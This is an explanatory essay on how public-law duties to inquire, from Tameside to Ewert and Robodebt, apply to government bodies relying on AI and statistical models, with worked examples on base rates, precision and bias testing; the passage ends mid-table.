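# What a deployer must investigate before relying on an AI model's outputs

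## What a deployer needs to know before relying on a model

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise files, sort applications and pick out cases for checking. An official then signs a decision that depends partly on the software's output. Public law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, requires that official to take reasonable steps to obtain the information the decision needs. English lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case. Where a model supplies some of the information, the public body also has to find out how far it can rely on the model.

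In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was a post-doctoral researcher at McMaster University when she applied. IRCC said her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed, and the duties it listed included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. *When AI gets it wrong*, by the immigration lawyer Deidre Powell (2026), reports that Adé had never done such work or described it in her application, and that IRCC reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the refusal letter's disclaimer from the Toronto Star's report. According to the disclaimer, generative AI had supported the processing, an officer had verified all the generated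 content, and the AI had neither made nor recommended the decision.

The source of the wrong duties is disputed. Adé's lawyer believes the software generated them. According to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), the department replied that an officer made the decision and that generative AI played no role in it. IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS*, a 2025 briefing note from the department, had already ruled out using generative AI to support decisions on applications. Either way, an officer signed off on a description that a quick check of the file would have shown to be wrong.

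That officer needed to know whether Adé had done this work, and could have found out in minutes from her employment documents. The department needed to know how often the software produces duties that are not in the file, for which kinds of applicant, and how often officers notice. Nobody can measure that from a single file, so someone has to run the software on many files, compare the results with the originals and count the errors.

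A deployer has to check separately whether the facts in a particular case are right and whether the system is fit for its use. A tool that summarises 99 in 100 applicants' files correctly still gets one wrong, perhaps by listing another person's job, so the officer has to read every file. An officer who catches that mistake learns very little about how accurate the tool will be on the next thousand files.

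How much each question matters depends on the kind of output. An officer can check a summary against the document it summarises, but a risk score has no original to check against. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, runs a model that estimates the probability of fraud in requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. If the model puts that probability at 80%, an officer can't confirm the figure from the claim form, only from the outcomes of earlier requests with similar scores.

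### Who built the system and who decides

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or decisions, and the developer is the organisation that trains the model, or builds the system and supplies it to others. DWP is both. Its public record of the fraud model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists no third party, so the department holds the training data and the design, although it withheld most of those details from publication. The Home Office is in a weaker position with the tools it uses in asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported in October 2026 that these tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A deployer like the Home Office did not choose the training data and probably cannot inspect it, but it can read what the developer publishes and run its own tests.

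Deployers also differ in how much of a decision they leave to the software. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) distinguishes three arrangements: a human in the loop, who actively decides with the software as an aid; a human over the loop, who supervises without taking part in individual cases; and a human out of the loop. Under the last two, a public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide that way. That may not be a significant issue when the software is only an aid, but Sales would still expect the official to exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and consider all the relevant data.

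Real processes do not always fit one label. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of its fraud model, reports that a person decides every request the model rates as high risk, and that the department approves some other requests automatically. Staff therefore review the requests the model flags, plus a control group, but may never see a fraudulent request that it rates as safe. Similarly, some of IRCC's tools can approve an application, but none can refuse one.

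Official descriptions of such systems need careful reading. In an October 2026 written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP told MPs that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true because a review is not a fraud investigation, but a claimant selected by the model still has to go through the review.

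### What a court examines

People can challenge a public body's decision through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the body acted lawfully. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, the judge looks at how the body reached its decision and does not substitute a "correct" one. The Institute for Government's *Judicial review* lists three main grounds: illegality (the body lacked the power), procedural unfairness, and irrationality (the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it). If the claimant wins, the court can quash the decision or declare it unlawful, though it has some discretion over the remedy, and the body may then lawfully reach the same result again. Of the 3,597 claims lodged in 2018, 184 reached a full hearing, and the government body won half of those.

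A model's mistake is therefore not a ground of review in itself. The claimant has to tie it to a legal flaw. Canadian courts have taken this approach to Chinook, an IRCC tool that pulls information from case files and helps officers generate notes. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, a general objection to the tool fails unless the applicant connects it to a concrete error, such as a failure to consider material evidence. Adé could probably do that, because her letter itself shows the error. A benefit claimant who suspects that a risk model is biased against people like her would find it much harder, because the department holds the evidence and English courts do not ordinarily order disclosure in judicial review. Sales proposes that courts could respond by using the duty to inquire, and that this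 duty should require an authority to make a reasonable examination of the risk of bias in the system it chooses.

### Why an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Judging whether a system is fit for a use means counting two kinds of error. In fraud detection, a false positive is an honest claim that the model flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it misses. A single accuracy figure, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, does not distinguish between them.

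Which measure of a model's performance matters most depends on how the model will be used. In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams gives the example of a toy system that has to pick out the suns from drawings of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It picks seven drawings, four of which are suns. Its accuracy, the share of all the drawings it classified correctly, is 10 out of 23. Its sensitivity, the share of the suns it found, is 4 out of 14, and its precision, the share of its picks that were right, is 4 out of 7. Williams notes that in a test for cancer, missing a patient may be the worse mistake, so sensitivity may matter more than accuracy.

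The base rate, meaning how common the target is among the cases the system receives, matters just as much. The table uses invented figures for a fraud model applied to 10,000 claims, 1% of which are fraudulent.

| | All claims | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 495 | 297 | 198 |
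| Accuracy | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 5% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 15% | 21% | 4% |

The model finds nine frauds in ten and gets 95% of all claims right. Yet of the 585 claims it flags, 495 are honest. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud there is. (A model that flagged nobody would score 99% for accuracy and catch no fraud at all.) The general relation is:

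precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, precision is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15%. If the base rate rises to 10%, two out of three of the same model's flags are correct, though its accuracy barely changes.

The columns for the two groups show that an honest claimant in group B is six times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. Because group B is small, the overall false positive rate is still only 5%, which looks tolerable.

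Low base rates occur in practice. DWP's fraud model identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected over three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. The 7,000 exclude any fraud the model missed, so they do not give the base rate, but they suggest that requests worth flagging are rare. DWP also reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random check. That is a real gain, but it does not give the model's precision. If random checks found fraud in 1% of requests, a model three times as good would be right in 3% of its flags.

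Whether that precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. When staff clear a request that the model flagged, the claimant waits a median of one extra day. The same precision would be indefensible if a flag stopped the payment.

### Testing before and after a system goes into use

A deployer gets figures like those in the table through pre-deployment evaluation, which means measuring how the system performs before anyone relies on it. For a fraud model, the deployer runs it on past claims whose outcomes the department knows. For a tool that writes summaries, people have to compare each summary with its source and count the invented facts and omissions, which roughly correspond to false positives and false negatives.

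A developer's evaluation may not carry over to a deployer's cases. If a developer tests the fraud model above on a sample in which half the claims are fraudulent, it can accurately report that 95% of flags were right. A deployer with fraud in 1% of its claims will find that only 15% of flags are right. Deployers can discover this gap before claimants do through local validation, which means testing the system on their own cases, with their own staff and for their own purpose.

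Bias testing compares error rates between groups of people, which takes more data than measuring an overall error rate. In group B, which has ten fraudulent claims, one more miss would lower sensitivity by ten percentage points. DWP compared how often its model flagged each group with how often staff then refused the flagged requests. The model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a smaller share of those groups' flagged requests. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often, but staff were no more likely to refuse their flagged requests. DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model and promised to retrain it.

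The method has two weaknesses. It treats a refusal by staff as proof that the flag was correct, so if staff were harsher on some group, the model would look better than it is. DWP could also test only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions.

Checking a model's inputs does not replace this comparison. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked at the same model on a visit to DWP, and IMA (2026) accepted that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in it. The model's results had still differed between nationals and non-nationals.

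Monitoring means continuing to measure a system's performance once it is in use. Sales wants courts to ask whether the human decision-maker considered a system's accuracy "in the live environment", which will probably differ from its accuracy in a trial because the cases change, fraudsters adapt, and staff get used to the tool. According to Open Rights Group, later spot checks of the Home Office's asylum summaries found higher error rates than the pilot had. DWP monitors more systematically, by mixing a random control group of requests in with the flagged ones. The staff who handle them do not know which are which. The department compares the two groups to measure how much better than chance the model is. The control group can also reveal fraud in requests that the model rated as safe, which a deployer would miss if it checked only the flagged cases.

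## How courts built the duty to inquire, 1976 to 2019

The duty to inquire takes its English name from a dispute about schools in Tameside, a borough east of Manchester. In 1975 the Labour council there decided to end selection by academic ability. Its five selective grammar schools would start becoming comprehensives open to everyone, or colleges for over-16s, in September 1976. The Secretary of State for Education approved the plan, which allowed the council to carry it out but did not require it to. Many parents objected. According to Richardson (2026), in *The 1976 Tameside power shift that changed UK public law forever*, the Conservatives made opposition to the plan central to their campaign for the May 1976 local elections, and they won.

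The new council had less than four months before the school year began. It decided to keep the grammar schools and to honour the places the previous council had given to about 3,000 eleven-year-olds, unless the parents wanted a change. Two of the grammar schools had 240 places free, and 783 children applied for them. The council planned to choose among them using school reports, records and interviews. Most of the teachers' unions opposed this. When the council asked 49 primary school heads for reports on the applicants, only three agreed.

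### What the minister had failed to find out

On 11 June the education secretary, Fred Mulley, ordered the council to carry out the old plan. He relied on section 68 of the Education Act 1944, which let him give directions to a council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting, or proposing to act, unreasonably. He pointed out that teachers had accepted new posts, building work had begun and staff were already planning courses. He also doubted whether an improvised selection procedure would be educationally valid. The council refused, so Mulley went to court. He won in the Divisional Court, lost in the Court of Appeal two weeks later, and lost again in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The judges gave their reasons that October in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976).

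The case depended on the meaning of "unreasonably". Mulley favoured comprehensives, but his lawyers accepted that this preference gave him no power to override the council. Lord Diplock, one of the five judges, took the word to mean conduct that no sensible authority, aware of its responsibilities, would have chosen. The law left the minister to decide whether the council's plan was that bad, and the judges could only check how he had reached his view. Diplock reduced that check to two questions that English courts still quote: whether the minister had asked himself the right question, and whether he had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" so that he could answer it correctly.

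Mulley's barrister conceded that the council had enough time to select pupils if the teachers cooperated. The question was therefore whether the unions' threat made it unreasonable for the council not to have dropped selection by 11 June. To answer it, Mulley needed to know how many head teachers would still refuse to cooperate after he declined to stop the council. If some would, he also needed to know how error-prone the selection would become, and whether that was bad enough to make the attempt unreasonable. Diplock found no sign that Mulley had considered any of this.

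The education department could easily have obtained some of the information. A former head teacher who had helped select pupils in Lancashire since the early 1960s swore that a panel of 20 teachers could fill the 240 places in a week, and the council had already recruited 20. In Barnet, in north London, eight panels of three teachers had regularly picked 850 pupils from about 3,000 in ten working days. One expert on Mulley's side thought selection would take twelve weeks. Lord Salmon found it incredible that the department did not know about the faster methods. Lord Wilberforce considered that the council had "completely exploded" the points about staffing, buildings and courses.

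Readers of the case differ about which of his two questions Diplock thought Mulley had failed. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, reads Diplock as holding that Mulley had not informed himself adequately. Diplock's own, narrower explanation was that Mulley had not directed his mind to the right question. The two failures are hard to separate, since someone who asks the wrong question will seldom gather the information needed to answer the right one. But on Diplock's explanation, *Tameside* itself decided very little about how much investigation is enough.

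A deployer can easily make Mulley's mistake. A department that wants to stop payments on any claim its fraud model flags may ask how accurate the model is, when it needs to know what share of flagged claims are fraudulent.

The House of Lords did not choose between the two kinds of school. Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, has Mulley telling MPs the day after the result that it was for Tameside to decide how to achieve an orderly start to the school year. (In December, Hansard records, an MP complained that Wilberforce had a fact wrong himself, because ministers had approved many of the changes to Tameside's schools as early as 1969.)

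### How much inquiry is enough

Later courts had to decide how much an authority must investigate, and the High Court collected their answers in a case about the remains of Richard III. In 2012 archaeologists from the University of Leicester obtained a licence to exhume remains from a car park, on the condition that they rebury the king in Leicester Cathedral if they found him. After they found him, the Plantagenet Alliance, a company whose subscribers included very distant relatives of the king, argued that the justice secretary should have consulted the public and the relatives about the burial place and then reconsidered the licence.

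In *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), the High Court drew six principles from earlier cases, at paragraph 100 of its judgment:

1. A decision-maker has to take only such steps to inform himself as are reasonable.
2. The public body, and not the court, decides what to inquire into and how intensively, provided its choice meets the rationality standard.
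3. A court should not step in just because it would have been wise to find out more. It should do so only where no reasonable authority, after making those inquiries, could have thought that it knew enough to decide.
4. The court should establish what material the authority had, and ask whether a reasonable authority with that material could have stopped there.
5. The duty arises from the need to reach a rational conclusion, and not from fairness to the person affected. In practice it may still require the authority to consult outsiders who have particular knowledge.
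6. The wider the authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has all the relevant material.

The rationality standard in the second principle is often called Wednesbury, after the town in the 1940s case about cinema opening that established it. A decision fails the standard if no reasonable authority could have made it. The High Court explained at paragraph 139 that a judge asks whether a rational decision-maker could have made the decision without considering the fact in question. If the decision-maker did not know the fact, the judge asks whether it was rational to go ahead without taking reasonable steps to find it out. The information must be so important, or so central, that the decision is irrational without it.

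The Alliance could not meet that test. The minister already knew that the cathedral was close to the original grave, that the Church of England and the Queen were content with it, that York Minster was not claiming the body, and that people in Leicester and York felt strongly. The Alliance's barrister could not name any significant fact that the minister lacked. The court thought a panel of experts might have been politic, but that the minister could rationally decide without one.

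"The department should have tested its software more" is therefore a weak claim. A claimant has to name the missing information and show why the decision could not rationally be made without it. A claimant would have a much better case if a department stopped payments without knowing what share of its model's flags were right, because that figure is central to whether the policy makes sense. Under the fourth principle, if a deployer's own spot checks turn up frequent errors, the court will judge its decision to stop investigating against those results, so a reasonable authority would probably have to investigate further.

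Breach of this duty is hard to prove, but *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* lists successful challenges in fields including planning, homelessness, taxation and the housing of asylum seekers. It also notes that courts apply the rationality standard with varying intensity depending on the context. Some academics want a stricter standard where AI is involved.

### When the applicant can supply the missing fact

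In *Balajigari and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019), the Court of Appeal decided four test cases about migrants whom the Home Office had refused leave to remain. In most of them, the earnings the applicant had declared to the Home Office did not match those on their tax returns. The question under the immigration rules was whether the applicant had been dishonest or made an innocent mistake.

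The applicants argued that the Home Office should have asked the tax authority, HMRC, how it had treated the errors. HMRC distinguishes careless inaccuracies from deliberate ones when it sets penalties, and the Home Office had a legal power to ask it for information. The Court of Appeal restated the six principles at paragraph 70, including the one about wide discretion, and then rejected the argument. It held that the power to ask HMRC did not create a duty to do so. HMRC might have many reasons for not investigating a return, such as the cost, so the lack of an investigation would not show that the applicant was honest. An applicant who had received a lower penalty, or none, already knew that and could tell the Home Office.

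The judges did hold that fairness required the Home Office to tell applicants if it was inclined to refuse them for dishonesty, and to let them respond before it decided. That made a separate duty to ask HMRC unnecessary.

*Balajigari* shows that the principle about wide discretion does not make it much easier for claimants to succeed. But the case may help a deployer of AI less than it helped the Home Office, because the court's reasoning depended partly on the applicant knowing the missing fact. An applicant who learns that an AI summary of her file lists the wrong job can correct it. She can't tell the department how often its software makes that mistake, or whether it does so more often for people like her, since only the department and perhaps the developer can measure that. Giving her a chance to respond therefore deals with the error in her own case but doesn't show the department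 how reliable the software is.

### A decision that rested on a bad estimate

In *Tameside* the complaint was that the minister lacked information. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice had plenty of information, including a statistical analysis by its own officials, but it lost in court because of how the officials had done the analysis.

The dispute was about the legal aid fees paid to solicitors who defend people in the Crown Court. A formula sets each fee, based partly on the number of pages of prosecution evidence. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, cut the maximum number of pages that count from 10,000 to 6,000. He said that a 2014 ruling, *Napper*, had caused officials to count more electronic evidence than the government had intended to pay for. The Legal Aid Agency estimated that this was costing £33 million a year. The lower cap would save between £26 million and £36 million,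 roughly cancelling the increase.

As Leggatt and Carr (2018), in *The Law Society v. The Lord Chancellor*, describe it, the agency reached its figure in four steps:

1. It divided cases by type of offence, and by whether they ended in a jury trial, a late guilty plea or similar collapse of the trial, or an ordinary guilty plea.
2. Within each group it compared spending in two financial years, after adjusting for the change in the number of cases. What remained was the change in the average cost of a case.
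3. It assumed that any rise in average cost came from a rise in the number of pages.
4. It assumed that any rise in the number of pages came from *Napper*.

The agency also compared the wrong pair of years. When officials noticed this and repeated the calculation with later data, they got £31 million.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, hired the economist Abigail Adams to examine the method, and she found two serious flaws. The third step ignored the length of trials and the number of defendants, which also affect the cost. In 2012–13 the average case with a trial of 40 days or more cost £50,164, and the average shorter one cost £1,502. Over the next three years the number of serious drug and high-value fraud cases with trials that long almost doubled.

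If a group has 100 cases in each year and the number of long trials rises from 5 to 10, those two averages imply that total spending rises from about £394,000 to £637,000. That is an increase of 62%, even if nobody changes the rules on counting pages. The agency's method would have attributed the whole £243,000 increase to *Napper*.

Adams's other objection was that costs were already rising before the ruling. The average cost of all trials rose by 16% between 2012–13 and 2013–14, but the costs judge did not decide *Napper* until November 2014. The similarity between the £33 million and £31 million figures was also evidence against *Napper* as the cause. The first comparison ended in March 2015, so it covered only a few months after the ruling. If *Napper* had caused the increase, that comparison should have shown a much smaller rise than the later one.

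The ministry's experts did not defend the analysis against either criticism. Leggatt and Carr held that the decision was irrational because no reasonable decision-maker could have relied on the £33 million figure. They also found the public consultation unfair because the ministry had not told the people it consulted that the analysis existed. They quashed the regulations.

By the time of the hearing, a government statistician had done a more sophisticated analysis, which put the effect of *Napper* at £27.8 million or £32.5 million, depending on the technique. Adams disputed his methods and found no statistically significant effect. The judges declined to settle that argument because, even if a proper analysis would have supported the same cap, the minister had based his decision on a defective one.

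### Why the legal aid case matters for models

The judges treated the case as one about irrational reasoning, which they distinguished from an unreasonable outcome, and did not use the Tameside name. A decision that a reasonable minister might make can still be unlawful because the reasoning behind it contains a serious logical or methodological error or because no evidence supports an important step. The case is therefore useful to anyone challenging a decision that depends on a quantitative model, since the claimant only has to show that the decision relied on a number that could not support it, not that the result was absurd.

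The error also has to be beyond serious argument. Leggatt and Carr accepted that an error may need an expert to explain it, provided that, "once explained, it is incontrovertible". If qualified experts can reasonably disagree, the challenge fails.

Some mistakes with AI systems would probably meet that test. One would be for the department to justify stopping payments by citing a developer's precision figure from a sample in which fraud was far more common than in the claims the department handles. Any statistician could demonstrate that error with simple arithmetic. Arguments about bias are harder to win under that test. DWP's figures on flags and on refusals conflicted for some groups, and experts can reasonably disagree about which should decide whether its fraud model is fair.

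The evidence needed also depends on how much weight the decision places on the number. The ministry had cruder evidence that *Napper* had raised costs. Between 2013–14 and 2015–16, the number of cases with 10,000 pages or more tripled, while the number with fewer than 6,000 rose by only 1%. The judges accepted that this made the belief that costs had risen because of *Napper* reasonable, and that a minister may choose a blunt rule that catches some of the wrong cases. The £33 million figure was different because officials had set the cap at 6,000 pages to recover about that amount. By the same reasoning, a department might need only modest evidence to use a model to decide which files staff open first, but if it stops payments above a certain score, it needs sound evidence for that threshold.

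A claimant has to find the error first, which can be the hardest part. The Law Society learned how heavily the minister had relied on the analysis only when he filed his evidence, three months after the case began. It then hired an econometrician, which few people refused a benefit or a visa could afford to do.

The Law Society did plead the Tameside duty by name in a later case, *Law Society v Lord Chancellor* (Singh and Jay, 2024). The Lord Chancellor had declined to implement in full an independent review's recommendation that criminal legal aid solicitors receive at least £100 million more a year. LexisNexis' *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2024) reports that the claim succeeded on the Tameside duty and irrationality, and that the Lord Chancellor had to retake the decision.

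### Similar duties in the EU, the US and Australia

Courts elsewhere have developed comparable rules, with different ideas of how closely to look.

The leading case in the European Union is *Technische Universität München* (1991). A university in Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty, and the European Commission refused because it considered that a European manufacturer made an equivalent one. The European Court of Justice held that an institution with discretion over a technical question must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially. The Commission had consulted a group of experts, but nothing showed that they knew enough about chemistry, biology and geographical science, the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had taken advice from people who did. The court therefore declared the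 decision invalid. This suggests that a deployer who has a system reviewed must choose a reviewer with the knowledge to judge it.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The road safety agency had scrapped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found connect to its choice, and it returned the decision to the agency. Like the English judges in the legal aid case, the court would not accept a justification that the agency's lawyers supplied afterwards.

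Australian law is much less demanding. In *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZIAI* (2009), a tribunal had rejected an asylum seeker's documents after a religious organisation said they were forged. He argued that the tribunal should have inquired further. The High Court of Australia recognised no general duty to inquire. It suggested only that a tribunal might err in law by failing to make an obvious inquiry about a critical, easily ascertained fact. The asylum seeker lost because nothing indicated that further inquiry would have produced anything useful.

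| | When the duty applies | What the court asks | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, *Tameside* | A public body needs information to make a decision | Could a reasonable authority have thought it knew enough? | The court quashes the decision |
| EU, *Technische Universität München* | An institution has discretion, especially over technical matters | Did it examine all relevant aspects carefully and impartially? | The court annuls the decision or declares it invalid |
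| US, *State Farm* | A federal agency makes or repeals a rule, or takes other final action | Did it examine the relevant data and explain its choice rationally? | The court sets the action aside or sends it back |
| Australia, *SZIAI* | A tribunal reviews a decision, and a critical fact is easy to check | Did it skip an obvious inquiry, and did that affect the outcome? | The court quashes the decision if the failure amounts to a jurisdictional error |

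An official who approved an invented job description without opening the applicant's employment letters might fail even the Australian test, because the fact was critical and the answer was in the file. The test would be of little use against a department that had never measured how often its software invents job descriptions. Measuring that requires studying many files, which is hard to call an obvious inquiry about an easily ascertained fact.

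## Two cases on unvalidated methods: Ewert and Robodebt

Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner in Canada, spent 18 years trying to make the prison service do that kind of study. He objected to five psychological and statistical tests that the Correctional Service of Canada used to judge how dangerous he was. Ewert is Indigenous (Métis), and nobody had shown that the tests worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) that the service had broken the law by relying on the tests without finding out whether they did.

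Over some of the same years, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare debts it had calculated with a method that anyone could have discredited by testing it on a few dozen files. The Canadian tests were scoring tools and the Australian method was little more than a division, so neither case involved AI in today's sense. But in both cases officials relied on a method for years without checking its results against reality.

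### Five tests and eighteen years of complaints

Ewert was serving two life sentences, for murder and attempted murder. The service used these tools to assess prisoners like him:

| Tool | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Psychopathy, from personality and past behaviour; staff also used it for the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | The risk of a new violent offence within a set period in the community |
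| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide | The same kind of risk, for sex offenders |
| Static-99 | The long-term risk of sexual and violent reoffending among men convicted of a sexual offence |
| Violence Risk Scale, sex offender version | The risk of sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

Officials took the scores into account when they set Ewert's security level, considered whether to recommend parole, and refused him escorted trips outside prison. Matychuk reports in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the trial judge compared the scores to "branding".

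To build an actuarial test such as Static-99, researchers study people released in the past, find the characteristics associated with reoffending, and assign points to them. Each score corresponds to a reoffending rate in that group. Suppose 40 in 100 non-Indigenous men with a certain score reoffended. If only 25 in 100 Indigenous men with the same score reoffend, applying the 40% figure to them overstates their risk by 60%. The test could also understate their risk, which would endanger the public.

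Psychologists call this cross-cultural variance. Stephen Hart, a psychology professor who testified for Ewert, thought the five tests probably had some, because their developers had worked mostly with non-Indigenous people. He could not say whether it was small enough to tolerate or profound. A 2013 study suggested the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous people, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small.

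Ewert first complained in April 2000. As Matychuk describes, the service told him that August that a psychologist, Marnie Rice, saw no particular reason why one of the tests would be invalid for Indigenous men. In February 2003 it told him that it had asked the Alberta Board of Psychologists for advice, but it never got any. That June it said it was reviewing its assessment tools, and in 2005 it closed his latest complaint because the review was not finished. Meanwhile, an employee had written in an internal email that the tests artificially inflated the risk ratings of Indigenous prisoners, and had added, "I suspect that the inmate will win his case."

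Ewert lost at first, in the Federal Court in 2007 and the Federal Court of Appeal in 2008, both times partly because the review was under way. The government's lawyer told the appeal judges that the service would give Ewert some explanation that autumn. When the case came to trial again in 2015, there was no evidence that it had done so, or that it had finished the research. According to Matychuk, the research still did not exist when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2018.

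The service could have done the research. It had already studied other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, and one of its own witnesses said that the UK, the US and Australia had checked their tests for bias.

### What counts as "all reasonable steps"

Section 24(1) of Canada's Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the correctional service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about a prisoner is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible".

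The courts disagreed about what Ewert had to prove. The trial judge thought he only had to raise a reasonable challenge to the tests' reliability. The Court of Appeal required him to prove that the tests gave false results for Indigenous people, or were likely to. Matychuk points out that Ewert could not realistically meet this standard, because only the prison service was in a position to produce such evidence.

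The Supreme Court held that Ewert had to prove that the service had not taken all reasonable steps to make sure the tests were accurate, but did not have to prove that they were inaccurate. In practice, a prisoner may need to show that the service had some reason to doubt its information, which Ewert could easily do.

Seven of the nine judges found a breach. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for them, reasoned that the service had known of the concern since 2000 but had done nothing to check these five tests, although research was feasible, and had kept using them on Indigenous prisoners without qualification. The Act separately requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. Indigenous prisoners were already more likely to get higher security ratings and served more of their sentences before first release, and a biased test could make both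 problems worse.

The government argued that section 24(1) required only accurate record-keeping, and that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, since it only predicts well or badly. Wagner replied that the service must then take steps to rely on scores that predict well. The government had defended the tests as more objective than a clinician's judgment, which he thought made checking them more important. The same reasoning would apply to a department that buys an AI model because it expects the model to be more consistent than its staff.

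Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté dissented. They read "information" as facts about a prisoner, such as age, criminal record and courses taken. The next subsection lets prisoners ask for corrections to such information, and they thought the word should mean the same thing in both places. On their reading, the service would break section 24(1) if it recorded a 98th-percentile score as an 89th-percentile one, but not if the test itself was poor. A prisoner who objected to the test could seek judicial review of a decision based on it. Rowe accepted that the service's long, unexplained delay might make its actions unreasonable.

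He also asked whether the majority's duty would require the service to validate its tests separately for Métis people, for those who live on reserves, and for women, and how well a test must predict before it counts as accurate. The majority did not say. Ewert's own life shows why the first question is difficult. A white family adopted him at six months old and he grew up in a suburb, so the service might learn little about him from a study of Indigenous prisoners in general.

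Every deployer that tests for bias has to decide which groups to compare. The majority's reasoning suggests starting with the groups for whom someone has already raised a credible concern.

### The limits of Ewert's victory

Ewert also brought claims under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, and all nine judges rejected them. To show that the tests deprived him of liberty or security arbitrarily, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. To succeed on equality, he needed evidence that the tests actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk, or led to harsher treatment because of it. Hart's evidence proved neither point because nobody had done the research, and that same lack of research was why Ewert won his claim under the statute.

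Cunliffe (2020) argues in *Charter Rights, State Expertise* that the Supreme Court's approach places a demanding burden of proof on people who challenge the state's specialist knowledge. She draws attention to Rice, the government's only expert on whether the tests were accurate, whose opinion the service had relied on in 2000. Rice had co-developed two of the five tests, and the trial judge criticised her for not disclosing in her report that she was an author of their manuals. He found her evidence of little help. A deployer that asks only the developer whether a system works would rely on the same kind of evidence.

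The Supreme Court granted Ewert a declaration that the service had breached section 24(1). The declaration did not overturn any decision about him, and the court did not restore the trial judge's order against using the test results in his case. To keep using the tests, the service had at least to research whether, and how much, they were subject to cross-cultural variance. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for Indigenous prisoners, or qualify or modify their use. The court set no deadline and did not arrange to supervise the research. It is unclear whether the service has since completed research that meets this standard.

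*Ewert* also does not establish that every public body must validate its tools. The duty came from a statute, which demands much more than the rationality standard that English courts apply under *Tameside*. (A Canadian government directive has since set testing requirements for automated decisions.) *Ewert*'s treatment of warnings carries over best to other jurisdictions. A department that could have investigated a credible concern about its software but ignored it for years would struggle to defend that as rational in any of them.

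### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services began Robodebt in July 2015 to recover benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The department therefore used income averaging, dividing a year's earnings by 26 and treating the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that was more than the person had declared, the system calculated a debt.

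A person might earn $26,000 over 13 fortnights, lose the job, and then receive a benefit for the next 13 fortnights while earning nothing. Averaging the income over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 per fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $13,000 of income while on the benefit.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified version of those rules, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, a claimant can earn $200 without losing any of it, and each further dollar earned reduces it by 50 cents. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200. The person in the example correctly received $600, so the system would find an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, when there was none.

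The table applies the same invented rules to two other people as well.

| Earnings and benefit | True overpayment | Debt under averaging |
|---|---|---|
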